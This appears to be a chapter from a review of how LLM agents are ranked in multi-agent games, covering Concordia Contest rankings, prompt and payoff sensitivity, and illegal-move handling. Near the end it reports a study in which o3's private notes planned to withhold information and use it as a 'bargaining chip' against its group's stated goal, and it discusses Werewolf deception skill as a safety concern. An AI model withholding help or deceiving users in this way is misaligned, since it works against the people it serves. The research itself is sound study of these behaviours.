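The effect was much smaller in the 22-game tournament described earlier, where changing the group of opponents moved a model's rating by 8 points on average. He and colleagues also compared the models' actual win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with those predicted from their ratings. The difference was at most 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases, and the largest differences were about 4 percentage points.

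This is good evidence that no model does much better than expected against weak opponents in general, or against strong ones. But the test could miss a cycle completely. In the example with A, B and C, all three agents have equal ratings, so each has two similar opponents. Each wins half its matches against them, as predicted, even though the prediction is wrong for every pair.

The test also averages over many matchups. If the effects of individual matchups are unrelated, averaging over n of them shrinks their typical size by a factor of about the square root of n. For example, if an agent's typical advantage or disadvantage against a particular opponent in a particular game is 50 rating points, only about 7 points would remain after averaging over 54 matchups (three opponents in each of 18 games). An average change of 8 points is therefore compatible with much larger effects in single pairings.

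Averaging helps much less when the opponents resemble one another, because their matchup terms then shift the rating in the same direction. In Exploding Kittens, nine of the top 20 agents came from the same training method, so an agent that did badly against one of them would probably do badly against several. Matchups also affect the ranking more when ratings are close. A matchup worth 30 points can easily reorder two agents whose ratings differ by 10, but not two whose ratings differ by 200.

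The choice of opponents should therefore matter little in a broad tournament where agents of very different strength play the same varied opponents over many games. It should matter much more in a single game among a few leading models, especially if several come from one developer or the players vote on the outcome. It also matters when an agent will later face opponents unlike those in the test. Ananda Kumar recommends publishing a rating, a record of matches won and lost, and results against outside opponents, and stating which of these supports any claim that an agent is the best.

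## The Concordia Contest and its conflicting rankings

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the rankings from the Concordia Contest, which was part of NeurIPS 2024. The winner had placed anywhere from second to thirteenth in the first phase, depending on how the results were combined. The agent that ranked first by Elo rating in that phase ranked last of six by Elo in the final, behind a baseline agent.

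### What the teams built

The 25 teams submitted only scaffolds, and every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared ways of using a model. Agents could call the model only a limited number of times per step. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other players while also considering its own expected profit. Another entry, in2ai_megamind, chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents.

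*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses the same software but the opposite design, testing Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol with the same scaffold. Neither design can show whether the best scaffold depends on the model, as the Splendor matches suggested it might.

Concordia works like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a program called the game master decides what happens. The contest had five settings:

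- In Reality Show, contestants play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and talk before each choice.
- In Pub Coordination, friends want to meet at the same pub but prefer different ones, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, merchants negotiate the price of fruit over several rounds.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, they can win higher wages for everyone, but anyone who keeps working still gets paid.
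- In State Formation, the elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and must keep their own villagers' support.

Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that also benefited others. They added some uncooperative co-players to see whether agents could avoid being exploited.

During the development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The ranking then came from 14 held-out scenarios, which kept the same five settings but changed the time, place, number of players and co-players.

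### Residents and visitors

An agent played each scenario in one of two roles, resident or visitor. The contest took these roles from Melting Pot, an earlier set of game-like tests for trained agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) defines resident mode as the case where copies of the tested agent outnumber the background players, and visitor mode as the reverse.

The two roles can reward different behavior. An agent that never strikes could do well as a visitor, because the other workers may win the raise without it. It would do badly as a resident, because most of the workers would be copies of it and the strike would fail. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the report on a similar competition in 2023, makes the same point about shared resources, which may survive one greedy player but not many.

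### Five rankings of the first phase

In the first phase, the entrants played with the organizers' background players, not with one another, so an Elo "match" compared two agents' separate results. Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents by three of the voting rules described earlier and by an experimental method called Evaluation without Aggregation. The other methods average an agent's repeated runs of a scenario, while this one compares the runs separately and combines the results with Iterative Maximal Lotteries.

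These are the ranks of nine of the 26 agents, with some names shortened. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo rating | Elo | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
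| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| best_option_agent | 1558 | 6 | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 |
| v2v_agent | 1553 | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
| synthetic_tom | 1523 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= |

The methods rank the 26 agents fairly similarly overall. The Elo order has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Copeland, 0.96 with Iterative Maximal Lotteries, 0.94 with Ranked Pairs and 0.87 with Evaluation without Aggregation. A few agents still change rank substantially between methods, and among the leaders, taehun_cgcal changes the most.

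Some of these changes in rank are smaller than they look. Iterative Maximal Lotteries puts super_agent, v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal on the same level, just below in2ai_megamind, because the three beat each other in a cycle. Taehun_cgcal's fourth place under this rule is therefore close to its second place under Copeland. Under both rules, it beats 23 of its 25 rivals.

The Ranked Pairs column is probably mislabeled. According to the Copeland scores, in2ai_megamind beat all 25 rivals. Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place, but in this column in2ai_megamind ties with super_agent. The published Ranked Pairs scores also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores must. In one place, Smith and colleagues describe the table as showing Evaluation without Aggregation. The most likely explanation is that the column shows Copeland scores computed from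 the separate runs.

If so, both of taehun_cgcal's low places come from comparing agents run by run, and the choice of voting rule had little effect on them. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in three runs, and agent B scores 0.4 each time. A has the better average, 0.5 against 0.4, but B wins two of the three runs. An agent with a few excellent runs and many ordinary ones would drop in rank the same way, although we can't tell from the ranks alone whether this happened to taehun_cgcal.

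### How large the gaps were

The five highest Elo ratings lie within 26 points. in2ai_megamind's 24-point lead over taehun_cgcal gives it an expected score of about 53%, so taehun_cgcal should have had the better result in almost half of their comparisons. Even the first agent's expected score against the last is only 73%.

The rating tables have no error bars, so readers cannot tell which of these gaps are real. By contrast, Trivedi and colleagues found very little overlap between the leading teams' 95% intervals in the Melting Pot contest, which ran each submission for 80 episodes on 51 held-out scenarios.

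The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 of the 25 submissions beat the best baseline. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between scenarios, Smith and colleagues found that only five were clearly better than rational_agent. Most of the order in the middle of the table could therefore be due to chance.

### The final

The five agents with the highest Elo ratings went on to a cross-play final, in which they played with one another and with rational_agent. Smith and colleagues say that the eventual winner was never in the top five during the first phase, but in their own tables it is in the top five under Elo, Iterative Maximal Lotteries and Copeland.

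The choice of method affected which agents reached the final. If the organizers had picked the top five by Evaluation without Aggregation, or by the column labeled Ranked Pairs, taehun_cgcal would not have qualified. The agent loss_aversion_agent took the last qualifying place by only 4 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 51% against the next agent, and then came third in the final.

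| Agent | Elo rating in the final | Elo rank | Rank under all three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1459 | 5 | 6 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1433 | 6 | 4 |

The three voting rules agree because the final had no cycles, meaning that each agent beat every agent below it in the voting order. The official prizes went to the same top three agents, and in2ai_megamind and super_agent received honorable mentions.

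in2ai_megamind's last place is much less certain than taehun_cgcal's win. Elo rates in2ai_megamind 26 points below the baseline, while the voting rules rank it two places above. The rankings could differ this way if it narrowly beat super_agent and rational_agent but lost heavily to the top three, since the voting rules ignore margins. The order in which Elo processed the matches could also have contributed. When Smith and colleagues computed Elo over both phases together, in2ai_megamind was 32 points above the baseline.

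Its fall from the top is harder to explain away. It did better than each of the three prizewinners in head-to-head comparisons in the first phase but lost to all three in the final. The most obvious difference between the phases is the co-players. The organizers built the background players around simple patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Choosing a personality to suit the opponent may work better against such players than against agents that reason about everyone else. This is a guess, since no experiment changed only the co-players, and without error bars, chance could also explain the fall.

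The organizers also changed how they ranked the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation had said in its announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, that it would rank them by average score. Smith and colleagues used Elo instead because random differences between versions of a setting made raw scores hard to compare. The change probably had little effect in the first phase, where they found that the Elo order closely followed the average scores after rescaling.

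### Which abilities the scenarios demand

The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum. To find out what made scenarios hard, Smith and colleagues had tagged the settings before the contest with the abilities they expected agents to need. Five tags each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, and discouraging antisocial behavior.

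They take this as a sign that the contest tested cooperation as intended. But the tags are hard to separate from the settings, because in the published list only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag and only Reality Show has the tag for following conventions. Agents may be bad at coordinating, or Pub Coordination may be hard for some other reason.

Smith and colleagues then estimated each agent's abilities with measurement layouts, a method introduced in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023). That paper gives the example of an agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may have forgotten where the reward was, been unable to get there, or not understood that hidden objects still exist. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the last explanation becomes the most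 likely.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, give a simple version of the calculation, which they applied to the Melting Pot contest. Each demand contributes one factor to an agent's expected score. If the scenario makes the demand, the factor is the agent's ability to meet it. If not, the factor is a base chance, which is the same for all absent demands. Suppose there are two possible demands, and an agent has a base chance of 0.9, a negotiation ability of 0.8 and a persuasion ability of 0.5. Its expected scores are then

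neither demand: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

negotiation only: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

both demands: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

Because the factors multiply, skill at negotiating cannot make up for poor persuasion. The abilities are unknown, so a computer works backward from the known scores to the range of abilities that could plausibly have produced them.

For the Concordia agents, Smith and colleagues kept only the tags associated with lower scores, and added the setting and the resident or visitor role as further demands. The best agents differed from rational_agent mainly in their ability to persuade. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior.

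These profiles are suggestive at best. The layouts predicted unseen results about as well as a simple linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. For some agents, all three did worse than always guessing the agent's average score, so Smith and colleagues published profiles only for agents whose results the layout predicted reasonably well. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that, in a related version of the method, results from a single agent cannot show whether the agent has more of an ability or whether that ability counts for more in the tasks. Differences between agents on the same scenarios are therefore safer to interpret than any one agent's profile.

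The method can still show that a ranking rewards the wrong thing. In the Melting Pot contest, Tešić and colleagues found that the highest-scoring entries had the highest base chances, meaning they did best in scenarios that made none of the cooperative demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner used a hand-written strategy for each environment.

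### Lower scores on held-out scenarios

Several Concordia entrants reported that their agents scored much higher during development than on the held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues concede that the results may partly reflect overfitting, in which a team tunes its agent to the particular scenarios it can see.

Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. A team that submits whichever version scored highest is choosing partly by luck, so its score should drop on a second test even if the scenarios stay the same. Luck seems to have played a considerable part, because entrants described the public leaderboard as volatile, and several tried to make their agents more consistent instead of aiming for the top places. Entrants also complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which made earlier scores a poor guide to later ones. Of the 20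 teams that answered a survey after the contest, 14 felt that limited computing power had held them back, including in running their own tests.

Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that their 14 text-only scenarios cover a small part of the situations that call for cooperation, and that they tested only one model, Gemma 2. The model sometimes produced meaningless output, and entrants found that their agents would say one thing and then do another. A scaffold could therefore have ranked higher by correcting mistakes that a stronger model would not make, and the ranking might well be different with a current model.

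## Rules, prompts and scoring within the same game

A scaffold can change the models' ranking only if it affects some models more than others. The same is true of the game's difficulty, the wording of the prompt, the size of the payoffs, the time a model gets to think and the rule for illegal moves. The Concordia Contest tested many scaffolds on one model, so it could not show whether a scaffold helps some models more than others.

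### One scaffold for thirteen models

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had 13 models negotiate in three scenarios based on business-school courses. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a single price. The other two, a job offer and a license for an invention, involve several terms, so both sides can gain by trading concessions. Each pair of models met 12 times per scenario and swapped roles halfway.

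The score is a model's share of the gain from the deal. If a contractor would accept as little as $1,000 for a job and the homeowner would pay up to $1,500, the gain is $500, and a price of $1,300 gives the contractor 60% of it. The ratings come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that predicts these shares and corrects for roles and for who speaks first. A model rated 0.2 above its opponent is expected to get 55% of the gain.

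The models played the tournament once with a basic prompt and once with a scaffold that had them track the other side's preferences and plan their goals and tactics for each round. These are the ranks without and with the scaffold:

| Model | All scenarios | Several terms | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 2 → 4 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 → 9 | 8 → 10 | 3 → 7 |
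| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 → 7 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 4 |
| Grok-3 | 5 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 9 → 8 |
| Grok-4 | 6 → 3 | 6 → 3 | 5 → 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 → 5 | 7 → 5 | 7 → 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 → 6 | 1 → 4 | 11 → 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 4 → 10 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 10 → 8 | 11 → 8 | 10 → 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 → 11 | 9 → 12 | 12 → 12 |
| o4-mini-high | 12 → 13 | 13 → 13 | 8 → 6 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 13 → 12 | 12 → 7 | 13 → 13 |

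The overall rankings with and without the scaffold correlate at 0.77. GPT-5.2 and Grok-3 were almost tied without the scaffold, but Grok-3 led by 0.22 with it, well beyond the error. However, no pair of models had a clear order without the scaffold that clearly reversed with it, at least when all scenarios are combined.

In the job-offer scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-3-Mini probably switched order when the scaffold was added. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 came first, 0.97 ahead of Grok-3-Mini. With it, Grok-3-Mini was 0.43 ahead. The published intervals for each model's distance from Gemini 2.5 Flash are about ±0.26. The gap between these two models should be about as precise, because every pair met equally often.

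Zhu and colleagues conclude that weaker models gain most from the scaffold. The best evidence is a separate test in which each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, and the score was the total gain as a share of the maximum. With the scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.80 to 0.90, while GPT-5, which had little room to improve, rose from 0.96 to 0.97.

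The results of matches between the models support this conclusion less strongly. The same three models came last overall in both tournaments, and the gap between first and last place widened from 0.58 to 0.68. Since every model received the scaffold, a model could rise in the ranking only by benefiting more than its rivals. GPT-5.2 may have fallen because its opponents improved. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 against business students in a price negotiation. Only GPT-5 received the scaffold, which had no clear effect on GPT-5's share.

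The choice of scenario changed the rankings more than the scaffold did. Rankings with and without the scaffold correlated at 0.64 in the scenarios with several terms and 0.81 in the price scenario. Rankings from the two kinds of scenario correlated at only 0.33 without the scaffold and 0.29 with it.

### More time to think

Many models let the user set how long the model reasons before answering. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) entered OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in the same tournament twice, at medium and at high effort. The high-effort version considered more possible continuations and won more often. The same model can therefore rank above or below a competitor depending on its effort setting.

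A higher effort setting does not always improve a model's score. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in games, GPT-5.5 with plain prompting scored 58.3 at high effort and 60.1 at its ordinary setting. With an agent scaffold, it scored 67.8 at high effort and 66.8 at the ordinary setting. Both differences are well within the error. The scaffold may matter more than the effort setting in these games, since it brought high-effort GPT-5.5 from 9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 to almost level with it.

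### Multiplying the payoffs

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, changed only the numbers in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of the same model played each other, and each had to keep its own total penalty low. These are one player's penalties in each round:

| | Other testifies | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Testify | 6 | 0 |
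| Stay silent | 10 | 2 |

Suppose the other player stays silent with probability p. Testifying then costs 6(1 − p) on average, and staying silent costs 10(1 − p) + 2p. Staying silent is worse by

4 − 2p

which is positive for every p. If every penalty is 100 times larger, the difference becomes 100 × (4 − 2p), which is still positive. The same holds for plans covering all ten rounds, because the multiplication changes every plan's expected penalty by the same factor and the best plan stays the best. In theory, then, the change matters no more than writing prices in cents instead of dollars. This assumes that a player cares only about the penalties and reads the numbers correctly.

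Han and colleagues tested six models at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. With 40 pairs of players in each combination, that makes 12,000 pairs. These are the shares of choices in which the five main models stayed silent, which counts as cooperating, at four of the scales:

| Model | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 2 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 71% | 73% |
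| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 42% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 44% | 41% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 91% | 65% |

Grok cooperated least of the five models at the smallest scale and most when the penalties were doubled. Its interval does not overlap any other model's at either scale, so its change in rank is clear. The order of the other four changed much less.

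The table ranks how cooperative the models are, not how well they play, and different models never played each other. But pairs that cooperate more receive lower total penalties, so a benchmark that scored each pair on its joint result would almost certainly rank Grok last at one scale and first at the other.

The language of the prompt also changed how much the scale mattered. In English, Grok's cooperation rate varied by 86 percentage points across the ten scales, compared with 64 points over all languages. But differences between languages are hard to interpret because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximize their reward.

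Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated 80% of the time when told it was selfish and 7% of the time when told it was cooperative. Han and colleagues suggest that the model may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, since the prompt described a criminal interrogation. That seems likely, so an instruction meant to set a goal can have the opposite effect in some models.

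### Different words for the same rules

*MEMO* (2026) provides direct evidence that prompt wording can change the ranking of models. It used five prompts with the same rules for Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards and one round of betting. One prompt had a gladiator theme, another described a spy mission, and a third was casual and friendly. Against the same opponents, the winners of some pairings changed, and so did the ranking. Some of this could be luck, because a single hand of Kuhn poker depends heavily on the cards.

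A change of wording can also affect one model's behavior but not another's. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared three descriptions of a game in which players make claims that others can challenge. With the original story, GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the situations where its hidden value was low, and Claude Haiku in 59%. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 65% of these situations and Claude Haiku in 58%. Which model bluffs more may therefore depend on the description, but each figure comes from only ten games between copies of the same model.

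Other games are less sensitive to prompts. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) tried 625 combinations of prompts in a game about sending coded clues past an eavesdropper. The prompts had little effect on the results of either Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B, and model size mattered much more. However, the larger model is almost nine times the size of the smaller, so this result is weak evidence about models of similar strength.

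A prompt can also improve play without changing the ranking much. In another test on 20 of their card games, Shadarevian and colleagues had language models play against programs with fixed strategies. Showing the models the opponent's program raised their results by 0.72 chips per game on the same deals. The models' earlier ratings still predicted the differences between them, with a model rated one chip higher winning about 1.1 chips more against these programs.

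### Scoring every decision

The order of the legal moves in the prompt can change a model's decisions. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three small models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, on five two-player games with hidden information. When they reversed the list of moves, Qwen changed 21% of its decisions, OLMo 27% and Mistral 19%. A player that always picked the first move on the list would have changed every decision, so position alone does not explain the models' choices. The exception was Liar's Dice, where OLMo changed 84% of its decisions and Mistral 93%.

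This experiment shows that the models' behavior changed, but not whether their ranking by results would change, because some moves are equally good. Rescaling the payoffs in the same games had a smaller effect, shifting the models' choices by 2% to 12% on average.

Kingston and colleagues compared each decision with an equilibrium strategy computed almost exactly. They also asked the models, in a separate prompt, what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or dice. These checks reveal failures that a win rate misses, since a bad decision can still win a hand.

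In Kuhn poker, OLMo always made the same choice in each seat, whichever card it held. Yet when judged against equilibrium play, 83% of its choices were almost as good as the best available one, compared with 78% for Qwen, which did respond to its card. Betting and passing are often worth the same at equilibrium, so a player that ignores its card can appear competent until it meets an opponent that notices the pattern.

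The models' belief scores also differ. Qwen chose a move that suited its stated belief 18 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral 8 points more often, and OLMo no more often than chance. The prompt that asked for beliefs described the opponent differently from the prompt that asked for a move, so some of the mismatch between beliefs and moves may come from the wording.

These diagnoses also depend on the prompt and on the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. With an earlier version of the prompts, it was Mistral that ignored its card in Kuhn poker, while OLMo mostly responded to it. OLMo also began responding to its card when Kingston and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2.

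### Illegal moves and unusable replies

Suppose a strong agent proposes an illegal move 10% of the time and a weaker agent never does. If the first illegal move loses the game, the strong agent has a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 moves. If it gets three retries per move and its attempts are independent, the chance rises to 99.6%. If the evaluator replaces each illegal move with a random legal one, the strong agent finishes every game, but about four of its 40 moves are random. The weaker agent could win nearly every match when an illegal move loses the game, but few when retries are allowed.

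Illegal moves are common enough for their handling to matter. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) found illegal-move rates from under 1% to about 40% among six mostly small or older models playing the board game Ludo. In *ChessArena* (2025), 31% of the games with a winner ended because a model could not give a legal move, and 25% ended in checkmate. Models also made more illegal moves when the prompt did not list the legal ones.

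In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a game ends if a model gives more than two invalid replies while choosing a move. Of the errors, 62% were replies the software could not read and 38% were illegal moves. A ranking under this rule therefore measures both chess skill and how well models follow formatting instructions.

Retries help less if a model repeats its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the software adds the failed move and an error message to the transcript and prompts the model again. It cites a Chinese chess benchmark in which a third of all calls in one protocol's failed trials produced rejected moves.

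The rule for handling illegal moves hardly matters when models almost never make them. Ananda Kumar replaced each illegal move in Exploding Kittens with a random legal one, but gave the models a list of legal moves. Gemma-4-31B chose an illegal move only 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and Qwen3-30B never did.

### What to publish with a ranking

To let others reproduce a ranking, evaluators need to publish at least these settings:

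- **Model:** the exact version, the thinking effort and the temperature. Han and colleagues left their sixth model out of the main results because its provider had labeled it a preview and could replace it under the same name.
- **Prompts:** the full text in every language, including the stated goal, the payoffs as printed, and the list of moves in its original order.
- **Scaffold:** the code, and what the agent remembers between games. When Kingston and colleagues gave OLMo a summary and a transcript of recent hands, the share of its Kuhn poker decisions that never varied fell from 100% to 29%.
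- **Failed replies:** the number of retries, what happens after the last one, and how often each model needed them. Han and colleagues counted a third failed reply as testifying, which can only lower a model's cooperation rate.
- **Matches:** the co-players, the roles, the number of episodes and who goes first. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage in PieArena.
- **Scoring:** the exact rule, since counting wins instead of chips rearranged the card-game ranking, and counting matches instead of games changed the leader in Exploding Kittens.

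Evaluators should also publish the raw record of play, because the analysis can contain errors. The first version of the bluffing study reported that neither model ever bluffed under the two new descriptions, but recalculating from the raw records showed that this result came from an error in the analysis.

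## Winning, cooperating and being safe

A ranking that anyone can reproduce may still not measure what readers think it does. A high game score might suggest any of four things about an agent:

- **Ability to win:** it gets better results than its co-players.
- **Ability to coordinate:** it can fit its actions to those of others who want the same outcome.
- **Willingness to cooperate:** it helps others even when it gains nothing by helping.
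- **Safety:** it does not cause serious harm, including to people outside the game.

### What a Werewolf rating shows

Winning often as a werewolf shows that a model can win, and that it can probably coordinate to some extent, because the werewolves have to keep their stories consistent. But it is weak evidence that the model is willing to cooperate, since the werewolves win or lose together and each helps itself by helping the other.

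The rating measures a skill that harmful deception requires, but not the tendency to use that skill outside the game. Its meaning for safety is open to dispute. A high rating can be seen as a warning, because an agent that can mislead several suspicious players might also mislead its users, or as harmless, because werewolves are supposed to lie and every player knows this. A low rating isn't reassuring either, because an agent that lies badly will lose, as will one that refuses to lie. Evaluators learn more about such tendencies by recording what agents do than by counting wins, as He and colleagues found when they checked how often models kept a secret word out of their clues.

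### Coordinating in a survival game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, craft tools and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. In the main experiment, all three agents run on the same model and can send messages and keep private notes.

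ALEM scores these joint tasks separately from ordinary ones. These are the results at the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward:

| Model | Joint tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.2 | 7.5 |
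| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.4 ranks second on ordinary tasks but ties for tenth on joint tasks, while Gemma 4 26B ranks sixth on ordinary tasks and second on joint tasks. The two models' 95% intervals don't overlap on either score, so this is a ranking reversal. GPT-5.4 traded with its teammates more than any other model did, which suggests that its low rank on joint tasks was not due to unwillingness to help.

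Tessera and colleagues conclude that coordination is a bottleneck separate from individual skill, but the evidence for this in the table comes mostly from GPT-5.4. The scores for coordination and individual skill have a rank correlation of 0.67 across all 13 models and 0.86 without GPT-5.4, so models that score higher on one usually score higher on the other.

An experiment that prevented agents from sending messages gives better evidence that joint and ordinary tasks measure separate abilities. Without messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% on joint tasks, but only from 13.8% to 11.6% on ordinary tasks. Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 8.8% to 3.8% on joint tasks and rose slightly on ordinary ones. The content of the messages probably matters too. When messages were allowed, 36% of Gemini's dealt with timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's.

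Results from teams of identical agents may not carry over to mixed teams. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams, and each scored lower on joint tasks than its three models averaged in single-model teams. The mean drop was 3.3 percentage points, but five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. In a team of Gemini and two Gemma models, reassigning the roles changed the joint score from 5.0% to 8.6%, so even the best coordinator's results depend on its teammates and its role.

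### Helping when it costs nothing

An agent may be able to help others and still not do it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who had each piece, and sending a piece cost nothing. Every agent had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue.

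A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for information, sending it and submitting finished tasks. The table shows the number of tasks each model completed as a percentage of that total. In one variant, software made all the requests, so any shortfall should come from agents not sending information. In the other, software answered every request, so any shortfall should come from agents not asking for information or not submitting finished tasks.

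| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. This shows that a more capable model can cooperate less. Across the eight models, output in the normal game had a rank correlation of 0.08 with general capability, measured by people's votes between chatbot answers. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the study does not show that capability and cooperation are unrelated.

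The gap between o3 and o3-mini almost disappears when software makes the requests, so it may not reflect a difference in willingness to help. o3-mini's score drops in this variant, which is odd because it answered 95% of requests in the normal game. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle. If so, a low score in this variant doesn't always mean that a model is unwilling to help.

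Other evidence also suggests that o3 was unwilling to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues found plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39% of o3's private notes, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip." A small bonus for each piece of information it sent nearly tripled its output. Spelling out the best policy raised output by 83%, so part of the problem may have been that o3 did not understand what the goal required.

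### Cooperation in 38 games

Willingness also varies widely in games where helping has a cost. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 classic games, including auctions, bargaining and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ten games about cooperation, the models cooperated between 1.5% and 71.5% of the time:

| Cooperation rate | Models, from most to least cooperative |
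|---|---|
| 69–72% | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 48–57% | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 |
| 31–40% | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking), GPT-4.1 Mini, Ministral 14B, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3 |
| 15–29% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking), GPT-5.3, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 Nano |
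| 1–9% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano |

GPT-5 Mini ranks second to last here, although it led every family of games in the tournament by He and colleagues. A model can therefore be good at winning but less willing to cooperate than most others.

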